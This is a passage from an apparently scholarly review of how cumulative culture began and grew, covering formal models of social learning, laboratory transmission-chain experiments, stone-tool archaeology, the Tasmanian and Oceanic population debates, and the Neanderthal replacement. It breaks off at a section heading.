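If the change is positive, people improve on what they inherit, and if it is negative, the skill decays even though everyone copies the best person available. The change is zero at the critical population, which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577).

If *a*/*b* is 8, the skill needs about 1,670 learners. If people get slightly better at copying, so that *a* falls by a tenth, it needs only about 750. A population of 1,000 would lose the skill in the first case and improve it in the second. The same small gain in copying has a larger effect on harder skills:

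| *a*/*b* | Learners needed | Learners needed if *a* falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 51 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 750 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 4,550 |
| 12 | 91,400 | 27,500 |

A wide spread of results helps because everyone copies only the best person, so the failures disappear after one generation and the lucky successes remain. If copying were perfect, as when a computer duplicates a file, *a* and *b* would both be zero and nothing would improve. *N* counts all the people who can learn from one another, so it may be much larger than a village or band. Henrich also shows that if some people copy only their parents, improvement slows but the critical population stays the same.

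Critics have questioned both the Gumbel curve and the assumption that everyone finds and copies the best person. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the Gumbel curve with a normal curve, which has fewer extreme results. The model still had a critical population size, but a population that stayed above about 500 lost little by shrinking, because extra people add less to the best result under a normal curve. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the best result by about 1.8 standard deviations with a Gumbel curve and by only 0.6 with a normal curve.

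However, copying errors matter more under the bell curve. If a skill requires a population of 1,000, cutting the average copying loss by a tenth lowers that requirement to about 340 under the bell curve, compared with about 500 under the Gumbel curve. So although this criticism weakens the argument that large populations matter, it strengthens the argument that small differences in learning do.

The other assumption is more vulnerable. Vaesen examined a later version of the model, by Powell and colleagues, in which people first learn from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult, usually one of the best. When Vaesen changed the model so that people chose the second teacher at random, or preferred someone of typical skill, population size no longer had an effect. Vaesen points out that the ability to identify the most skilled people and wait for a chance to learn from them may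 itself have been one of the mental advances that the model was supposed to do without.

### Why the ability rarely evolves

If slightly better copying has such large effects, it is puzzling that other apes haven't evolved it. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, suggest that the ability greatly benefits an animal only where it is already common. The first animals to have it have the burden of extra brain tissue or a longer childhood, but find almost nothing around them worth copying.

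In the simpler of their two models, a skill adds *D* to an animal's fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and reproducing. An animal working alone discovers the skill with probability *d*. An imitator watches *n* members of the previous generation and acquires the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise tries to discover it alone. With probability *g*, the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless. If learning costs the same either way, the ability to imitate can spread from a few individuals only if its own cost is less than

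[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] × (1 − *g*) × (1 − *d*) × *D*.

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *n* animals has discovered the skill.

Suppose an imitator watches three others and the environment changes once in ten generations. If 30 percent of animals discover the skill alone, the ability to imitate is worth 41 percent of *D* to the first imitator. If only one in a thousand discovers it, the ability is worth 0.27 percent of *D*, because the first imitator will almost never meet an animal that has the skill. In a population of only imitators, the same skill would spread from 0.1 percent of animals to 96 percent in seven generations. Allowing for environmental changes, a little over half the population would have the skill on average. The ability to imitate would then be worth about 200 times as much as it was to the first imitator.

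The difficulty is therefore greatest for skills that individuals can hardly ever invent. Before researchers trained one of the chimpanzees in Zambia to use the vending machine, the chimpanzees could have learned the trick from each other, but none of them knew it. Boyd and Richerson found the same barrier in their other model, in which a skill can improve by degrees over generations. Simpler social learning doesn't face this barrier. A young monkey that follows its mother to a good feeding place can learn by itself what to eat there, without a biologically demanding new ability.

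Explanations of how our ancestors got past the barrier are speculative. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) proposes that growing dependence on simple social learning prepared the way. Boyd and Richerson mention that learning by observation could also have started as a by-product of something else, such as complex vocal communication. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) gives a related explanation for why cumulative culture is rare. In its model, accurate copying evolved when learning alone was demanding and infrequent, and it was more robust when skills were simple and problems easy. A species would seldom meet all of these conditions at once, so even if a small change was enough to start cumulative culture, that change may have been unlikely.

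### Brains and knowledge growing together

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains, learning habits and group size evolve together. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. A bigger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of death. Knowledge lowers that risk, and groups that know more can feed more members. Individuals learn alone or from a parent, and may later learn from other adults in their group. Genes determine their brain size, how often they learn socially and how well they pick out knowledgeable teachers.

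Muthukrishna and colleagues varied four conditions between runs: transmission fidelity (from 0.75 to 1), how much of its brain an individual could fill by learning on its own (from 0.1 to 0.9), how much knowledge improved survival, and how strongly reproduction favoured the best informed. In most runs, the simulated species ended up relying mainly on individual learning. In a narrow range of conditions, it came to depend almost entirely on social learning, and increases in knowledge, brain size and group size promoted one another.

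The range depended on where the species started. If everyone already learned socially, heavy reliance on social learning could last when fidelity was above about 0.85. If everyone started with individual learning, it evolved only when fidelity was close to 1. This gap is another form of Boyd and Richerson's barrier, because a species can sustain social learning under conditions that would have prevented it from evolving. Skill at individual learning also helped. When only the best informed reproduced, brains grew quickly at first, but the population then became too uniform, got stuck with individual learning and was more likely to die out.

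The figure of 0.85 is specific to this simulation, so we can't infer anything about the fidelity of real apes from it. Fidelity also stayed fixed throughout each run, so the model can't show how a species' fidelity might rise from 0.75 to 0.95. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that if fidelity could evolve, natural selection would increase it.

They compared their simulated species with real ones without adjusting the model to fit. Among simulated species that relied on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72. In real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. Among simulated species that mostly learned alone it was 0.42, and most other kinds of animal show a weaker link than primates. But this is a modest success, because the rival view that large brains evolved to manage social life also predicts a link between brain size and group size in primates.

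### Knowing what to try

The models so far treat improvements largely as lucky accidents. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) gave simulated people semantic knowledge, a learned sense of what things are like and what they are for. The people start with six items and make new ones by combining up to three at a time. Ten items allow 285 combinations, few of which work. A small neural network learns which items play similar parts in successful combinations, so someone who has painted a log red will probably try blue paint. Children inherit this sense of what goes with what, but they have to make or copy the items themselves.

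Populations with either semantic knowledge or social learning did better than those with neither, but their progress soon levelled off. Populations with both found about twice as many items as those with social learning alone. Each copied success improved people's sense of what might work next, which led them to more discoveries for others to copy.

Yaman and colleagues then gave the same task to 1,243 people, some working alone and some in groups of six. Some participants saw pictures of stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols that followed the same hidden rules. Although group members could copy each other, groups that saw symbols found no more distinct items than computer programs that combined items at random.

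This gives some support to the view that human success depends on working things out as well as on copying. But people also learn most of what they know about stones and branches from other people. Semantic knowledge speeds up cultural accumulation and is partly a product of it, so a population can build up better ways of searching along with better tools.

### Threshold, acceleration and ceiling

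The models give much stronger support to the claim that cumulative culture starts only beyond some threshold than to the claims that its growth then keeps accelerating or has no ceiling. People often conflate these three claims.

| Model | Threshold | Accelerating growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, several learners per teacher | Yes, at *np* = 1 | No, spread slows down | Yes, once most people have the skill |
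| Lewis and Laland | Yes, in the loss rate | Only with enough combination and modification | Depends on the same rates |
| Henrich | Yes, in population size | No, growth is steady | None, if *a* and *b* stay constant |
| Boyd and Richerson, simpler model | Yes, for imitation to spread from rarity | Not modelled | Yes, since there is only one skill at a time |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Yes, in fidelity and other conditions | Yes, for a time | Yes, from brain size |
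| Yaman and colleagues | None reported | Faster with both abilities than with one | Early levelling off with only one ability |

Lewis and Laland assumed that a group with more traits also has more events in a given time, which produced accelerating growth in some cases but not others. They compared two sets of groups in which losses made up 40 percent of events. In one set, invention from scratch made up 30 percent of events and combination and modification together made up another 30, and the groups levelled off at a few dozen traits. In the other, invention made up 10 percent and combination and modification together made up 50, and the number of traits grew exponentially into the hundreds. This is probably because invention stops adding traits once a group has all ten basic ones. Combination and modification then have to outpace losses on their own, which they can do at 50 percent of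 events but not at 30.

In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, acceleration comes from feedback between knowledge, group size and brain size. But brain size limits how much each individual can know, and the penalty for having a brain rises with the square of its size. They suggest that humans overcame this limit by dividing knowledge among specialists and by schooling, neither of which is in the simulation.

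In Henrich's formula, once the population is above the critical size, skill rises by the same amount every generation as long as *N*, *a* and *b* stay the same, so growth neither speeds up nor reaches a ceiling. Growth would speed up if greater skill supported a larger population, as it does in some models of economic growth. The effect would be weak, though, because doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69*b* to the gain per generation.

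The lack of a ceiling also depends on the assumption that a skill gets no harder to copy as it improves. Henrich treats complex tools as harder to learn than simple ones. If *a*/*b* rises with complexity, each population will improve its skills only until the losses in copying cancel the gains. This happens when *a*/*b* reaches about 7.5 for 1,000 learners and about 14.4 for a million. A population a thousand times larger could therefore sustain skills almost twice as hard to copy.

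## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

Most of these models assume that people can tell who is most skilled and copy that person, but end up slightly less skilled themselves. Experimenters can test this by giving volunteers a task and controlling what each one sees of the others' attempts. A generation in these experiments lasts only minutes.

In a *transmission chain*, the first person attempts the task without help. The second sees the result or watches the first person work, then tries the task and serves as the model for the third. If results improve along the chain, people are building on what they inherit. Derex and Brand point out in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* that one forgetful or stubborn person can break a chain. In a *closed group*, the same people work side by side for several rounds and look at each other's results. The experimenter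 can vary how many members a group has and who can see whom. This design is good for studying whom people copy, but less useful for studying how skills survive a change of generation, because nobody leaves and no beginner has to catch up.

### Improvement without understanding

A chain experiment in Lille shows how a population might arrive at a helpful practice that its members cannot explain, such as cooks adding ash to their maize. Seventy students, in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Each student had five tries, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and times of the last two.

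Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off the axle in the right direction. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, compared with a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.6 out of ten on the prediction test, and the fifth averaged 4.5.

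In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor, but their wheels were no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other.

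This is good evidence that people can improve a device without a correct theory of it, but the students had some useful intuition, since they tended to shift the weight in the direction that gives a better start rather than trying settings at random. The task also had only two principles and gave an exact time after each try, whereas someone improving a bow has many more features to get right and much vaguer feedback. Nobody had 25 tries alone, so the experiment can't show that five students in a chain do better than one student making the same number of tries.

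### What learners need to see

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, tested whether people must watch each other work to improve on each other's designs. They had 700 people in 70 small groups build paper planes to fly as far as possible, and varied whether participants could watch others fold, see the finished planes or receive teaching. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve, which is evidence against the idea that human culture depends on a special talent for imitation.

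Young children can also learn from a finished object. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) asked four- to six-year-olds to build something as tall as possible from sticks and plasticine. Children who had seen no example averaged 18 centimetres, compared with 28 for those who had watched an adult build a three-legged tower and 29 for those who had seen only the finished tower. No child without an example came up with the three-legged design. But only about one in ten of those who saw it built a full-sized version, so most learned something from the tower without reproducing it.

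People can see fairly easily how a paper plane or a stick tower was made, and most adults have folded a paper plane before. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, had groups build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, and found that they did need imitation. Derex and Brand also describe an experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues in which beginners learned to strike sharp flakes from flint. Some learners saw only the finished flakes, some watched an expert or an earlier learner at work, and others were taught by demonstration, gesture or speech. Those who were taught made more flakes, worked faster and wasted less stone, and speech helped more than gesture. Later experiments with other stone tools have not always found the same benefit.

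The complexity of the tool explains part of the disagreement. In a chain experiment with 624 people and two kinds of tool, both kinds improved, but teaching helped only with the more complex one. This agrees with the models in which accurate copying helps most with hard tasks.

### More people to learn from

Henrich's explanation of the losses in Tasmania implies that larger groups should be better at keeping difficult skills. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex's team divided 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched videos on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then drew one or the other on a computer in each of 15 rounds. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round the students saw the scores of the others in their group and could study one member's method step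 by step.

According to Derex and Mesoudi's summary of the results in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, larger groups were less likely to see their tools get worse, more likely to improve them, and more likely to keep making both kinds. Since everyone began with a demonstration of a good design, the experiment largely tested whether groups could keep knowledge they already had, which the Tasmanians failed to do.

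Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues tested chains of people on two tasks, editing an image and tying knots. In some chains, people could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in others from five. Techniques were again less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve when people could learn from five. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, that found a benefit from larger groups.

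Experiments with paper planes gave a different result. Caldwell and Millen found in 2010 that people who saw three earlier planes did not build better planes than people who saw one. However, everyone had the same total time to look, so those who saw three planes had less time for each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 543 students, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Participants saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation for a minute and a half each, with the flight distance shown beside each plane.

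Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.2 metres in chains with one model. It rose by 0.2 metres with two models and fell by 0.2 metres with four, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. People with more models had better planes to copy, since the best of four usually flies further than the best of two, but they copied less closely. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to keep in mind, although they note that planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

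They argue that the earlier experiments gave large groups an extra advantage, because participants could choose to look only at the best performer. In the image and knot experiments, participants mostly did so. Henrich's model assumes that learners can single out the best performer, so the plane experiment doesn't refute the model, though it does support Vaesen's objection to that assumption. The positive results don't exactly confirm the model either. As Derex and Mesoudi point out, most of those experiments let participants combine ideas from several people, whereas Henrich's learners copy only one.

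### How full connection reduces variety

Although more models sometimes help, Derex and Boyd (2016) found in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* that groups made more progress when members could not all see everything, in a task where progress depended on combining ideas. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier for a computer game about curing a virus and put them in 24 groups of six. Each player started with six ingredients, mixed three at a time, and received a score for each mixture. Two of the 56 possible first mixtures revealed a new ingredient, which opened the way to better mixtures and further ingredients.

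These two mixtures began separate paths, A and B, with equal rewards. After three steps along either path, a group could go further only by combining the third ingredient of path A with the third of path B, so it had to explore both.

In half the groups, all six players saw each other's results after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned.

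| Groups that found | Fully connected (of 12) | Partly connected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 6 | 11 |
| Third ingredient on path B | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them and went further. All seven were partly connected, and the chance of that would have been only about 1 in 440 if connection had made no difference.

The fully connected groups failed because their members made sensible choices. When one player found the first ingredient on path A, the others saw a higher score and copied it, usually within two trials. Their mixture then beat anything available at the start of path B, so anyone who tried path B would lose points for a while. These groups scored better early on, but on average they found nothing better after trial 35 of 72. In the partly connected groups, pairs copied just as readily, but they didn't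 know what the other pairs had found and often took different paths, so a visitor could bring a pair the ingredient it was missing.

Isolation did not guarantee variety. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs chose the same path, about as many as expected if each pair had chosen at random. In two others, pairs on different paths met too early, and the less successful ones switched to the better path before anyone had both ingredients.

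Derex and Boyd designed the game so that a group on one path would get stuck, so the experiment doesn't show how often real technology has this structure. They mention an earlier experiment in which better connected groups did better at searching a map for the most rewarding spot. Players in that experiment could jump from any place to any other, so an early success didn't stop them from reaching other spots. Derex and Boyd had already found that partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones in a different game, about building virtual totem poles.

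Ingredients in the virus game were also easy to copy, and nobody forgot one. A small isolated group may lose a skill that takes years to learn before any visitor arrives, and a visit may be too short to teach it again. Derex and Mesoudi therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best, and that amount to be higher for skills that are hard to learn. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, add that six people in a laboratory can easily be too closely connected, but most people in a city or country never meet, so more links would usually help.

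### One person with more time

A chain of four people has four times as long to work on a problem as one person who gets a single turn, so a fair comparison might give the lone person the same total time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, tested this with 570 students in Wisconsin. The students played the totem-pole game, in which players combine simple materials into tools and use them to make and decorate a pole. Some students worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Others had one session each, in a chain of four or a group of two or four.

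Scores rose along the chains and were higher in larger groups, as in earlier experiments. But people who worked alone for four sessions outscored both the chains and the groups of four. Players began each session with recipes for the tools already discovered but had to make the tools again. By the fourth session, lone players took 3.2 minutes to do this, while newcomers at the end of a chain took 8.7 minutes, even though the newcomers had fewer tools to make. Group members also wasted time by repeating each other's attempts. In groups of two, 45 percent of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four.

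The lone players had far more practice, so Derex and colleagues do not conclude that chains fail to accumulate knowledge. Real people can't add their descendants' lifetimes to their own, but they can pass on what they know, although each newcomer then needs time to learn it. In the chains, this training took 20 percent of a session after one handover and 35 percent after three. If that share kept rising, newcomers would eventually spend nearly all their time catching up, and progress would stall. A similar ceiling appears in models where skills get harder to copy as they improve.

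### What a laboratory leaves out

The main advantage of these experiments is random assignment. Large populations in the past usually differed from small ones in land, food and neighbours as well as size, and archaeologists can seldom tell how many people were in contact. When Derex and Boyd assigned similar students to one network or the other, little except the network could explain the result.

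In laboratory experiments, the experimenter decides what there is to discover. Derex and Brand advise researchers to test a task beforehand, so that it is too hard to solve in a few tries but easy enough for groups to improve within the session. That makes sense for comparing conditions, but it makes improvement in the laboratory weak evidence of how often knowledge would accumulate outside it. Most tasks also come with a score, whereas a person choosing between two canoes has to judge whether speed, capacity or durability matters most, and may need some knowledge of canoes to do so.

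Many of the tasks, including the planes and the wheel, involve improving something that already exists. Inventing a new kind of tool may take different abilities. Participants also have to keep going until the session ends. Outside the laboratory, someone who finds a craft too hard can take up an easier one, and the harder craft may then disappear.

The participants are the largest obstacle to using these results to explain human origins. Nearly all are university students, who can already read instructions, compare numbers and recognise that a high score is worth copying. Even when experimenters forbid them to speak, they rely on what they have learned from a culture that built up over many thousands of years. The experiments also vary group size, the connections between members and what people can see, but not how clever the learners are. They can therefore test what helps knowledge build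 up among modern humans, but not how small a mental difference would have been enough to start the process in an ape.

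## When and where human knowledge accumulated

Archaeologists can trace the growth of knowledge over more than three million years, though only through objects that survived. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) dates 103 innovations, from stone hammers to number symbols, by when each starts to turn up regularly, leaving aside earlier finds that are isolated or disputed. The table gives some of these dates, along with approximate dates for farming and writing, which are not on the paper's list.

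| Years ago | Innovation |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Stone hammers |
| 2.6 million | Oldowan tools, mainly sharp flakes struck from a stone |
| 1.7 million | Acheulean tools, including handaxes |
| 500,000 | Stone tools fixed to handles |
| 400,000 | Control of fire |
| 140,000 | Ornaments |
| 120,000 | Formal burial |
| 65,000 | Bows and arrows, fish traps |
| 45,000 | Needles with eyes, paintings of recognisable things |
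| 11,000 | Farming |
| 6,000 | Number symbols |
| 5,000 | Writing |

Of the 103 innovations, 18 appeared before 600,000 years ago, 33 between then and 100,000 years ago, and 52 in the last 100,000 years. The average wait for a new one fell from about 150,000 years in the first period to 15,000 in the second and under 2,000 in the third. Part of this acceleration comes from how finely the list divides recent finds, since ten of the 52 most recent innovations are kinds of picture or carving. But without those ten, the average wait in the third period would still be only about 2,400 years.

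The Oldowan and Acheulean toolmaking traditions each lasted at least a million years, or about 40,000 generations. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill. Toolmakers seem to have preserved their knowledge for a very long time and added little to it.

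The archaeologist Jonathan Paige warns in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022) that names like "Oldowan" hide some of the change, because archaeologists have never agreed on how much variation one tradition can contain. Paige also lists possible reasons for a real plateau: early humans had less dexterous hands, their childhoods may have been too short for learning anything harder, and they had few techniques to combine. Some of the mathematical models predict a plateau like this.

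### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when toolmaking became too complicated for one person to reinvent. They counted the steps in making each kind of tool, such as turning the stone, grinding an edge, or heating the stone so that it flakes more easily. For comparison, they also counted the steps for tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by people who had never made one before, and flakes struck at random in experiments. These took between one and six steps.

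Making a stone tool took one to six steps between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). It took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. Paige and Perreault, who ran the study, concluded that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Regular evidence of hearths, tools with handles and wooden structures comes from the same broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also dates the earliest cumulative culture to this period, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because fixing a stone to a shaft takes several prepared parts and often an adhesive, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

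Neanderthals made tools in nine to 13 steps, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, and some of their spear points were more complex than the blades modern humans made around the same time. Cumulative culture may therefore be older than the split between the two lineages, and a difference in toolmaking skill alone probably can't explain why modern humans replaced the Neanderthals.

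The date of 600,000 years ago is a minimum. A group could have passed on and improved a five-step technique long before that, and counting steps would not reveal it. The beginners in the comparison had also grown up with hammers and knives, so they may have managed more steps than an early human could have invented alone. Paige takes Thomas Morgan's flint experiment as evidence that even simple flakes are hard to make without someone to learn from.

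Paige's earlier estimate was very different. In a 2022 dissertation, Paige compared 1,197 collections of stone tools and estimated that toolmakers came to rely on cumulative culture about two million years ago, when they began to use techniques that random flaking was unlikely to produce. That fits better with Henrich's view that the process began well over a million years ago. Paige also found that accumulation most likely sped up within the last million years, but cautioned that uncertain dates and the larger number of recent sites could have affected this result.

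### How toolmakers taught each other

Colagè and d'Errico asked how people would have had to teach each of 103 innovations for it to survive. For each one, they scored various ways of learning to find the simplest that would be enough. They based the scores on evidence from living societies and from modern attempts to make the same objects, then changed 12 percent of them after consulting specialists.

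Research suggests that from about two million to 400,000 years ago, people mainly learned from experts who deliberately slowed down or exaggerated their movements. From about 300,000 years ago, experts mainly taught by demonstrating and explaining, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and words. In the last 75,000 years, learners increasingly had to master separate skills that they could learn in any order and reuse for different purposes. Someone who could make glue, for example, could use it on a spear or an arrow.

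Colagè and d'Errico's findings roughly agree with Paige and Perreault's date, since both studies find important changes in the last 600,000 years. But Colagè and d'Errico inferred teaching from the objects people made, so objects that were harder to make almost automatically implied better teaching. Their study can't show whether better teaching made these objects possible or the other way round.

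They found no abrupt change in how people learned, although change was faster between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago and again between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. They argue that this rules out a single biological change as the origin of the modern mind. *The Acheulean handaxe* raises another difficulty for that idea. A better brain around 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they then disappeared and came back later. A population is unlikely to lose a better brain and regain it, but small groups can easily lose knowledge.

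### What happened in Tasmania

Tasmania is the best-known case of such a loss. People walked there from Australia across a land bridge about 34,000 years ago, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the 18th century it had about 4,000 people, in an area nearly the size of Ireland.

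According to Henrich, the Tasmanians probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, tools with handles, nets, fishing spears, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs over about 8,000 years. In terms of his equation, isolation left them with too few learners to keep up their hardest skills. The economist Michael Kremer also included Tasmania when he compared land masses of different sizes.

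Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and that people who later learn from others choose them in many different ways. Henrich's model instead assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. He defends this assumption by arguing that if a population loses skills even then, it will surely lose them when people copy someone worse. That is a fair argument that skills would decline, but Vaesen's earlier simulations showed that a small population need not be the cause.

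Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a drop in skill would make people give up a tool. They imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets until an epidemic kills some of its members, after which it catches 90. The survivors could switch to hand lines, as Henrich's explanation requires, but they could also practise more, trade for food, or keep their nets because they have fewer people to feed.

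It isn't clear how much the Tasmanians lost. Fay and colleagues cite an archaeological review that found the Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Crenson writes in *Scientists can’t decide if shoulders of giants were broader* that Europeans found them without seaworthy boats or sewn clothing. Both descriptions could be accurate if the canoes were unfit for the open sea and the clothes were unsewn.

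Some of the tools may have become less useful. The climate warmed as the seas rose, so people may have had less need for fitted clothes or the bone tools used to sew them. It is harder to see why islanders would no longer have needed nets or fishing spears. The Polar Inuit took up kayaks again as soon as visitors brought them, so they had evidently still needed kayaks but lost the skill. Tasmania had no similar reintroduction before Europeans arrived. It is also a single case in which isolation and climate change came at about the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

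### Larger islands, larger toolkits

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten groups of Pacific islanders at around the time of early European contact. The largest group, Hawaii's, had 275,000 people. Kline and Boyd counted the tools each group used to get food from the sea, and the parts in each tool. In two examples given by Ridley, a newspaper columnist, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Groups with more people had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts on average.

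Islands are useful for this kind of test because the sea makes a group's population easier to define. On a continent, a group of 500 people may regularly learn from thousands of neighbours who aren't included in its count. Kline and Boyd gave this as a reason two earlier tests on continental groups found no effect of population size.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 farming and herding groups on several continents. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, used to estimate the risk of food running out, made no significant difference.

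Among hunter-gatherers the pattern is reversed. Collard and other researchers studied 20 such groups around the world and found that measures of risk predicted differences in their toolkits, but population did not. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a later study of North American hunter-gatherers that also favoured risk. The usual explanation is that specialised tools are worth the trouble where a failed hunt could mean starvation. How often a group moves camp also matters, in combination with risk. Some Inuit groups in Greenland made very complex equipment although only a few hundred people were in contact with one another. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a tally by Collard and colleagues in which over two-thirds of the tests did not support the population explanation.

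Defenders of the population explanation reply that these hunter-gatherers had so much contact with their neighbours that it is misleading to count each group's population separately. Collard and colleagues answer that their figures for the 40 farming and herding groups also left out contact, and population still had an effect. That answer is weaker if hunter-gatherers learned more from their neighbours than farmers did. The argument continued in *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), whose title calls the "Tasmanian effect" a red herring.

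Collard and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile the results. Population may matter more for farmers and risk more for hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers may share information more freely, which would make up for their smaller numbers. Or population may matter only in groups larger than about 12,000, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group they had studied.

The results also depend on how researchers measure complexity. Henrich's model treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, whereas Kline and Boyd counted tools and parts. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) uses the social scientist Herbert Simon's definition, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on each other, and finds that population matters much less under it.

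Even a strong correlation between population size and better tools wouldn't show which causes the other, because better fishing tools can feed more people. A larger population probably helps some societies keep and improve their technology, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that more people means better tools.

### Modern brains long before farming

Skulls that held brains about as large as ours date back roughly 300,000 years. If people had modern brains by then, over 95 percent of the time since passed before anyone farmed. The basic abilities needed for reading and arithmetic must also be very old, because people can learn both whether their ancestors stayed in Africa or reached Australia 45,000 years ago. Brains like ours may have been necessary for human dominance, but for a very long time they did not produce anything close to it on their own.

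Some later developments improved learning without any change in the brain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn mainly by watching, while herding societies use more explicit instruction. Compulsory schooling came with the Industrial Revolution, and printing helped preserve and spread knowledge. Larger populations could divide knowledge among specialists. A small town may have one doctor who has to know a little about everything, whereas a doctor in New York can specialise in one part of the kidney.

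Dense populations, writing and schools can only partly explain when and where knowledge accumulated, since they need explaining too. Farming made dense settlement possible in many places, but people had to know a good deal about plants and animals before they could farm. Climate probably mattered as well, because farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Even if cumulative culture began as late as 600,000 years ago, almost all the time since then passed before the first farms. The human case is therefore weak evidence that a small mental advantage leads quickly to great power.

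One objection is that early technology was more sophisticated than it looks. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes and nets may be older than 600,000 years and have left no trace. Colagè and d'Errico describe anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes's study of present-day African foragers, who may leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use perishable materials. An archaeologist digging up their camps in 50,000 years could easily underestimate the foragers.

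Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation had distorted their sequence. They scored each innovation on how well it survives and how easy it is to detect, and found no significant link between these scores and the innovations' dates. They also cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, which concluded that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was not a result of better preservation. These tests suggest that the order of known innovations is reliable, but they can't include any that disappeared completely.

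If early ropes and nets have been lost, cumulative culture could have started earlier than the surviving evidence suggests, and later progress could have been less sudden than it looks. But archaeologists would still find traces of thousands of years of cities and intensive farming, which leave marks on the land as well as durable objects. If people were already making sophisticated things from wood and fibre 300,000 years ago, it is even harder to explain why farming took so long.

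## When an advantage in knowledge became power over others

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago. About 5,000 years later, modern humans had replaced them, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Neanderthal brains were about the same size as ours, and some of their tools were just as complex. If a difference in knowledge decided the outcome, it was probably small at first.

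### How a small lead could end in replacement

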